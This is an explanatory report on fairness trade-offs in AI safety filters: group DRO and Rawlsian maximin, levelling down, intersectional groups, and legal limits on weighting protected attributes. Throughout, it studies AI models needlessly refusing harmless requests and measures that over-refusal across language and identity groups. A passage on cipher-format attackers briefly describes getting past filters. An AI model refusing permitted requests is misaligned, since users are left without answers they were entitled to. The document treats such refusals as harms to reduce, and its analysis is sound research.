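Small groups need confidence intervals. If a model has an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test items, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 85% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 92%. At 94% accuracy on 9,000 items, it is 0.25 points. A developer can therefore know quite precisely how much accuracy falls on the large group but know little about how much it rises on the small one. If two models scored 70% and 85% on separate sets of 100 items, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 4 to 26 points.

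Testing both models on the same items usually narrows the interval. Suppose the new model corrects 20 of the old model's errors on 100 items and makes 5 new ones. The gain is still 15 points, but the interval is now about 6 to 24. Halving its width would take four times as many items.

This formula fails when a model makes no errors, because the standard error comes out as zero. If a model answers none of 100 harmful test requests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of harmful compliance is still about 3%.

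## Is the worst-off group the right target? Fairness objections and replies

A curve of average accuracy against worst-group accuracy shows a developer which compromises are possible, but not which is fair. Group DRO favours the model that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Machine learning researchers often trace this rule to the philosopher John Rawls.

### The debt to Rawls

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or social position. He argued that they would judge each arrangement by how its worst-off members fared, a rule called maximin. They would therefore choose what Rawls called the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

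Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as a direct application of Rawls's theory, with predictive accuracy as the resource that people share. They also borrow his stability argument that a minority has reason to support an arrangement that does as much for it as possible. In their simulations, minority users show this support by continuing to use the system. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) calls the group DRO objective the "Rawlsian criterion".

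Schultz (2026) explains in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* that Rawls's theory covers the basic structure of society: the constitution, the courts, property, the economy and the family. According to Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Rawls called maximin "a macro not a micro principle" and said it was not meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. Choosing a guard model is closer to the doctor's decision than to writing a constitution.

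The difference principle also concerns how well people's lives go over the long run. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) objects that fairness measures based on worst-group error ignore absolute welfare and don't identify the people who are worst off in society. The group with the highest error rate may be doing well in every other respect. In Khorramrouz and Levy's tests, for example, Americans were among the groups that models protected least from insulting content.

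Nor does applying the rule to each system separately guarantee the best result overall. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes this point about algorithms, and Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, make a similar one about distributions in general. Suppose a company runs two filters and has two options for each. The figures are harmless requests wrongly blocked per 1,000:

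| Option | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1, option a | 10 | 10 |
| Filter 1, option b | 2 | 11 |
| Filter 2, option a | 10 | 10 |
| Filter 2, option b | 11 | 2 |

If we judge each filter separately, option a is better for both, because its worst group has 10 blocked requests instead of 11. But using option a for both filters gives each group 20 blocked requests in total, while using option b for both would give each group only 13.

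Citing Rawls therefore can't settle whether a developer should use group DRO. The rule needs a separate justification, starting with a comparison to the alternatives.

### Three rules and three models

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, proposed that classifiers should have equal error rates across groups. Its stricter condition, equalised odds, covers both false positives and false negatives, while the looser one, equal opportunity, covers only errors on people who merit the favourable outcome. If that outcome is an answer to a harmless request, equal opportunity requires the same rate of over-refusal in every group.

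A third rule is to minimise total harm, whoever suffers it. Suppose a developer tests three models on 9,000 harmless requests in English and 1,000 in Hausa, and every needless refusal is equally bad:

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Hausa | Total refusals | Highest group rate | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 20% | 470 | 20% | 17 points |
| B | 6% | 12% | 660 | 12% | 6 points |
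| C | 14% | 14% | 1,400 | 14% | 0 points |

Model A minimises total harm, model B does best for the worst-off group, and model C equalises error rates. But C is worse than B for both English and Hausa speakers. A Hausa speaker who cared only about getting answers would choose B, even though B still works better for English speakers.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a model with equal error rates across groups can't have a lower error rate for any group than the model that minimises worst-group error, as long as both are chosen from the same set of models. If the first model has error rate $e$ in every group, its worst-group error is also $e$. The second model's worst-group error can't be higher than that, so none of its groups has an error rate above $e$. Diana and colleagues note that one way to find the best equal-error model is to start from the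 worst-group solution and deliberately add errors to the groups that are doing better.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first makes the system flag more uncertain cases among Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Once flagging more cases would reduce accuracy unacceptably, the developer can still narrow the gap by missing more cancers among white patients, though this would help no Black patient.

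Methods that aim for equality while keeping accuracy high tend to worsen the better-off group's results automatically. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the classifier is least confident, and both groups contain such cases. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore usually means improving the worse-off group's results a little and worsening the other group's a little, instead of making all the changes in the worse-off group.

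Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's results. This alone doesn't prove levelling down, because the other group's gain might have required that loss. They tested this with a classifier that predicts who has a high income, using the "adult" data. Ordinary parity raised the rate of positive decisions for women and lowered it for men. Another version of the classifier gave women the same higher rate without lowering the rate or accuracy for men, so the men's loss was unnecessary.

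That version used a minimum rate constraint, which sets a minimum for every group instead of requiring equal rates. Lowering a better-off group's rate doesn't help to meet that minimum. The constraint could also raise women's rate to match men's, but this reduced accuracy more than a partial increase did. Developers still have to decide how high the minimum should be, which Mittelstadt and colleagues regard as a moral question that can't be answered mathematically.

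Levelling down can sometimes serve as a temporary way to press others to improve a system. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. They suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model that works badly for a disadvantaged group. But once a model is in use, refusing more harmless requests in English does nothing for Hausa speakers, because the two groups don't compete for answers. If a developer equalised harmful compliance by letting the model answer more harmful requests in English, the extra answers would also harm people.

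### Needless losses in better-off groups

The worst-group rule allows levelling down, though it doesn't require it. Suppose model D refuses 11% of the harmless English requests and 12% of the harmless Hausa ones. Its highest group rate is the same as model B's, so the rule ranks them equally, even though D refuses 450 more English requests than B and benefits nobody in comparison.

Ties like this can be common when only the worst result counts. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) reports that 83% of the entries in a 2021 search competition tied when judged by their worst result. Those scores were for single searches, where many systems can fail completely, so exact ties between group averages should be rarer. Even so, a developer can't tell from a rule that considers only the worst-off group whether the other groups are losing accuracy for a good reason.

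Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, add a condition to prevent needless losses. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other available model is better for some group and at least as good for all the rest. They choose the model with the lowest worst-group loss from the set $\mathcal{P}$ of Pareto-efficient models:

$$h^* \in \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{g} L_g(h)$$

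Model D is not in $\mathcal{P}$, because B is better for English speakers and just as good for Hausa speakers. Martinez and colleagues call the principle of excluding such models "no unnecessary harm".

A model that minimises a weighted average of the group losses is Pareto-efficient if every weight is above zero, because any model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a lower weighted average. This guarantee no longer holds if a weight is zero, and group DRO can push the weights of better-off groups so close to zero that avoidable losses in those groups barely affect training.

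With only two groups, the Pareto-efficient model with the smallest gap is also the one with the lowest worst-group loss. With three, minimising the gap and minimising the worst-group loss can select different models. Suppose one model has error rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, and another has 10%, 22% and 12%. Both can be Pareto-efficient, because the second has a lower error rate on the third group but higher error rates on the other two. The second has a smaller gap between its best and worst groups (12 points instead of 15), but a higher worst-group error rate (22% instead of 20%).

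A developer can also break ties by overall accuracy, as the fairness toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) does. Diana and colleagues offer a more flexible version, which minimises the overall error $\epsilon(h)$ while keeping the error of every group below a cap $\gamma$:

$$\min_h \epsilon(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_g(h) \le \gamma \text{ for every group } g$$

At a cap of 12%, B beats D because it makes fewer errors overall. If the cap rose to 13%, a model with rates of 4% in English and 13% in Hausa would also qualify. That model would refuse ten more Hausa requests than B and 180 fewer English ones. Developers would disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile, but the cap at least makes the choice explicit.

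### How much priority should the worst-off have?

A Pareto condition doesn't help when the worst-off group gains even slightly. Under the worst-group rule, lowering B's refusal rate in Hausa from 12% to 11.9% would justify raising the rate in English from 6% to 11.9%. B would then refuse one fewer Hausa request and 531 more English ones.

Harsanyi, a utilitarian economist, made this kind of objection to Rawls. He described a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, however much more good it could do for the healthier one. When Rawls replied that the principle was not meant for small decisions, Harsanyi answered that a whole society faces the same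 choice when it divides its medical resources.

Rawls defended maximin only for choices under uncertainty in which people can't estimate the probabilities, have little to gain above the guaranteed minimum, and could face outcomes they can't accept. Philosophers still dispute whether people would choose it even then. Johan Gustafsson has argued that they would not. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* that his argument assumes what utilitarians need to prove.

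Rawls's conditions rarely hold for over-refusal. A developer usually knows roughly how many requests arrive in each language, can update the model later and can estimate how much harm a needless refusal does. That is a good reason to give a badly served group extra weight but not absolute priority. The limits on group weights in the previous section do this, as does a floor, which gives a group priority only until its results are acceptable.

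Even Harsanyi accepted maximin as a practical approximation, because it requires fewer comparisons between one person's gains or losses and another's. A developer who can't say how much worse a refusal is for a nurse than for a novelist may find maximin useful for the same reason.

### Who decides what counts as a group?

Group DRO can protect only the groups that someone has defined, and it compares their averages. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes such methods as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that they can therefore miss the worst-off individuals. Suppose 95% of the people in one group face a 2% rate of needless refusals and the other 5% face a rate of 60%. The group's average is 4.9%, so if everyone in a second group faces a rate of 8%, group DRO will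 concentrate on that group instead.

According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls meant the difference principle to favour the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group, not only the single worst-off person, so averaging alone does not depart from his view. But he defined that group by how badly its members fare, whereas safety researchers usually define groups by language, identity or topic and only then measure how each one fares.

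Intersections cause a related problem. The table shows invented rates of over-refusal for prompts about four equally common kinds of people:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Christian | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a developer defined groups by religion and by gender separately, all four groups would have the same refusal rate, so none would stand out as the worst, even though the model refuses 30% of harmless prompts about Muslim women. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

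Tests on real models show that developers can't work out an intersection's results from those of its parts. Khorramrouz and Levy found that GPT-4o refused harmful requests about some combinations, such as a nationality with a transgender identity, more often than requests about transgender people in general. When two groups both had low refusal rates, the rate for their combination was close to the lower of the two if it included men and close to the higher if it included women.

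Subgroup fairness, which Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends the protection to a very large collection of overlapping subgroups, such as every combination of the recorded attributes. Their version for false positives requires

$$P(x \in g,\, y = 0)\;\big|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_g\big| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every subgroup } g$$

Here $\text{FPR}$ is the false positive rate for everyone and $\text{FPR}_g$ is the rate in subgroup $g$. The first factor is the share of all examples that are harmless and belong to the subgroup. In the table above, the gap for Muslim women is 10 points. They account for a quarter of the prompts, so if all the prompts are harmless, their score is 2.5 points. A subgroup with 1% of the prompts and a 40-point gap would score only 0.4 points. The formula discounts small subgroups because measurements of them are unreliable, but this also means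 it protects them least.

Multigroup learning instead requires a single model whose loss on each listed group is close to the lowest that a chosen class of simpler models can achieve on that group. The groups may overlap. This standard resembles the minimax regret of the previous section. Multicalibration, a related idea, requires the model's stated probabilities to be accurate within every listed group.

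These methods still depend on a list of attributes. Hashimoto and colleagues note that, for many real tasks, it is hard to define attributes that capture everyone who might be badly served.

People may also refuse to say which group they belong to. Lokhande and colleagues handle missing labels by considering the assignments that fit the known labels and the approximate size of each group, then training on the one with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, this training lowers an upper bound on the true group DRO loss. The method protects people who keep their identity private without guessing what it is, but only if someone has already defined their group.

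Choosing which groups to define is therefore partly political. Developers should publish their list of groups, explain what they left out and let affected people propose additions.

### When the labels are unfair

Martinez and colleagues assume that discrimination has not affected the training labels. If it has, as with the dialect bias described earlier, lowering a group's loss can make the classifier copy the annotators' prejudice more closely. Aiming for equal error rates or low total error has the same weakness, because both are also measured against the labels.

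One alternative, demographic parity, ignores the labels and requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider it suitable where past data are likely to reflect prejudice and nobody agrees on the truth. Demographic parity is a poor fit for ordinary safety traffic, because one topic may attract far more harmful requests than another, and equal refusal rates would then cause errors on at least one of them.

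If two prompts differ only in the name of a group, a model should usually treat them the same way. Developers can test this without relying on annotators to judge toxicity in each group, although a model that refused or answered everything would also pass. These matched tests can reveal unequal treatment but not whether the model applies the right standard to both prompts, so developers still need trustworthy labels for a sample of the prompts.

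### Refused users and people harmed by answers

Fairness researchers often assume that a classifier's mistakes harm the person it judges. In a safety system, needless refusals do harm the user, but the victim of a harmful answer is often someone else.

Group DRO puts refusals of harmless questions and compliance with abusive requests on the same loss scale. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.7 on harmless chemistry questions and 0.5 on requests for abuse aimed at disabled people. The objective treats the chemistry students as the worst-off group because their loss is higher, but the losses don't measure how bad a missing chemistry answer is compared with a piece of targeted abuse.

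Multiplying each group's loss by a severity weight would be a partial solution. If the developer considered abuse ten times as serious, abuse would have a weighted loss of 5.0 and take priority. But severity within safety data ranges from a rude joke to help with a weapon, and one multiplier would again let the most serious category outweigh every refused user.

A better approach is to compare users only with other users, and to protect third parties with separate limits:

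$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \text{FPR}_g(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR}_h(\theta) \le \kappa_h \text{ for every category of harm } h$$

This adapts the limits that Diana and colleagues use. $\text{FPR}_g$ is the rate of needless refusals in user group $g$, $\text{FNR}_h$ is the rate of harmful compliance in category $h$, and $\kappa_h$ is the highest rate the developer will accept there. The limit could be 0.1% for weapons and 2% for insults. Without these limits, a model that answers everything would solve the problem trivially, because it never refuses a harmless request. If no model meets all the limits, the developer has to either relax one openly or keep the system away from the category it covers.

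Each group targeted by insults needs its own limit, because its members have a claim to equal protection even if none of them uses the product.

### Groups full of attackers

"Worst-off" is a misleading name for some groups. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests written in a cipher, 950 from people trying to get past a filter and 50 from puzzle enthusiasts. If the model answers many of the harmful requests, its accuracy on the group is low, but the attackers get what they want. The people with a fairness claim are those the answers could harm, not the attackers.

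Minimising the highest rate of harmful compliance is sensible here even without Rawls's argument, because attackers can choose which format to use. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests in 19 formats and 40% in a twentieth. If attackers use the formats equally often, about 3% of their requests succeed. If they discover the weak format and all switch to it, 40% succeed. The worst-group rate is therefore a better guide than the average to what a determined attacker can achieve. This also answers Harsanyi's objection, since the worst case is no longer unlikely when someone is trying to cause it.

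The same argument does not apply to over-refusal, because harmless users don't look for the format that the model refuses most often. The 50 puzzle enthusiasts still matter, but they can easily repeat their request in plain text. A Hausa speaker who knows no other language can't avoid a faulty filter so easily. A developer who has to choose between the two groups should give more weight to errors that users can't avoid.

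### Does weighting by protected attributes break the law?

Training that gives extra weight to a race, religion or sex uses that attribute deliberately. Someone outside the favoured group might call this unequal treatment. Privacy law covers a separate question, which is whether a developer may process the data at all.

It matters whether the developer uses the attribute in training or in making decisions. Group DRO uses it to set weights during training, and the finished model applies the same function to everybody. Hardt and colleagues' correction requires each person's group when a decision is made. So do the minimum rate constraints of Mittelstadt and colleagues, which adjust the cut-off separately for each group. Diana and colleagues consider it an important advantage of worst-group training that the model doesn't need protected attributes as inputs, because using them to make predictions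 is illegal in areas such as credit and insurance. In employment, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act prohibits adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Leaving the attribute out of the finished model may not be enough, since the developer still chose the weights with groups in mind. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that New Haven had engaged in unlawful unequal treatment when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to liability for discrimination. But the court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

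Choosing training weights is more like designing an exam than discarding its results. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that developers can sometimes take race into account while building a model without discriminating against anyone, and that courts should examine the particular technique before asking whether it needs special justification. Her argument is most persuasive when the weights correct a known failure and make the model little worse for others. It would be harder to defend weights that the developer knew made the model much worse for one racial group.

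In the EU, the Race Equality Directive prohibits less favourable treatment on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, including in access to publicly available goods and services. It allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantage, but a private developer can't assume this covers its own choice of weights.

The legality of levelling down also varies by jurisdiction. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. They conclude that US law, which emphasises equal treatment, has repeatedly accepted such solutions, while EU law is much more complex on this point because it gives more weight to equality in practice. A company that answered a discrimination claim by making its model worse for everyone might therefore have a defence in some courts,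 even though the change would not help the people who complained.

These questions matter most when groups describe the users themselves rather than what they write. Giving extra weight to harmless comments that mention Muslims is less likely to count as unequal treatment of users, because it changes how a classifier treats everyone who writes such comments, whatever their religion.
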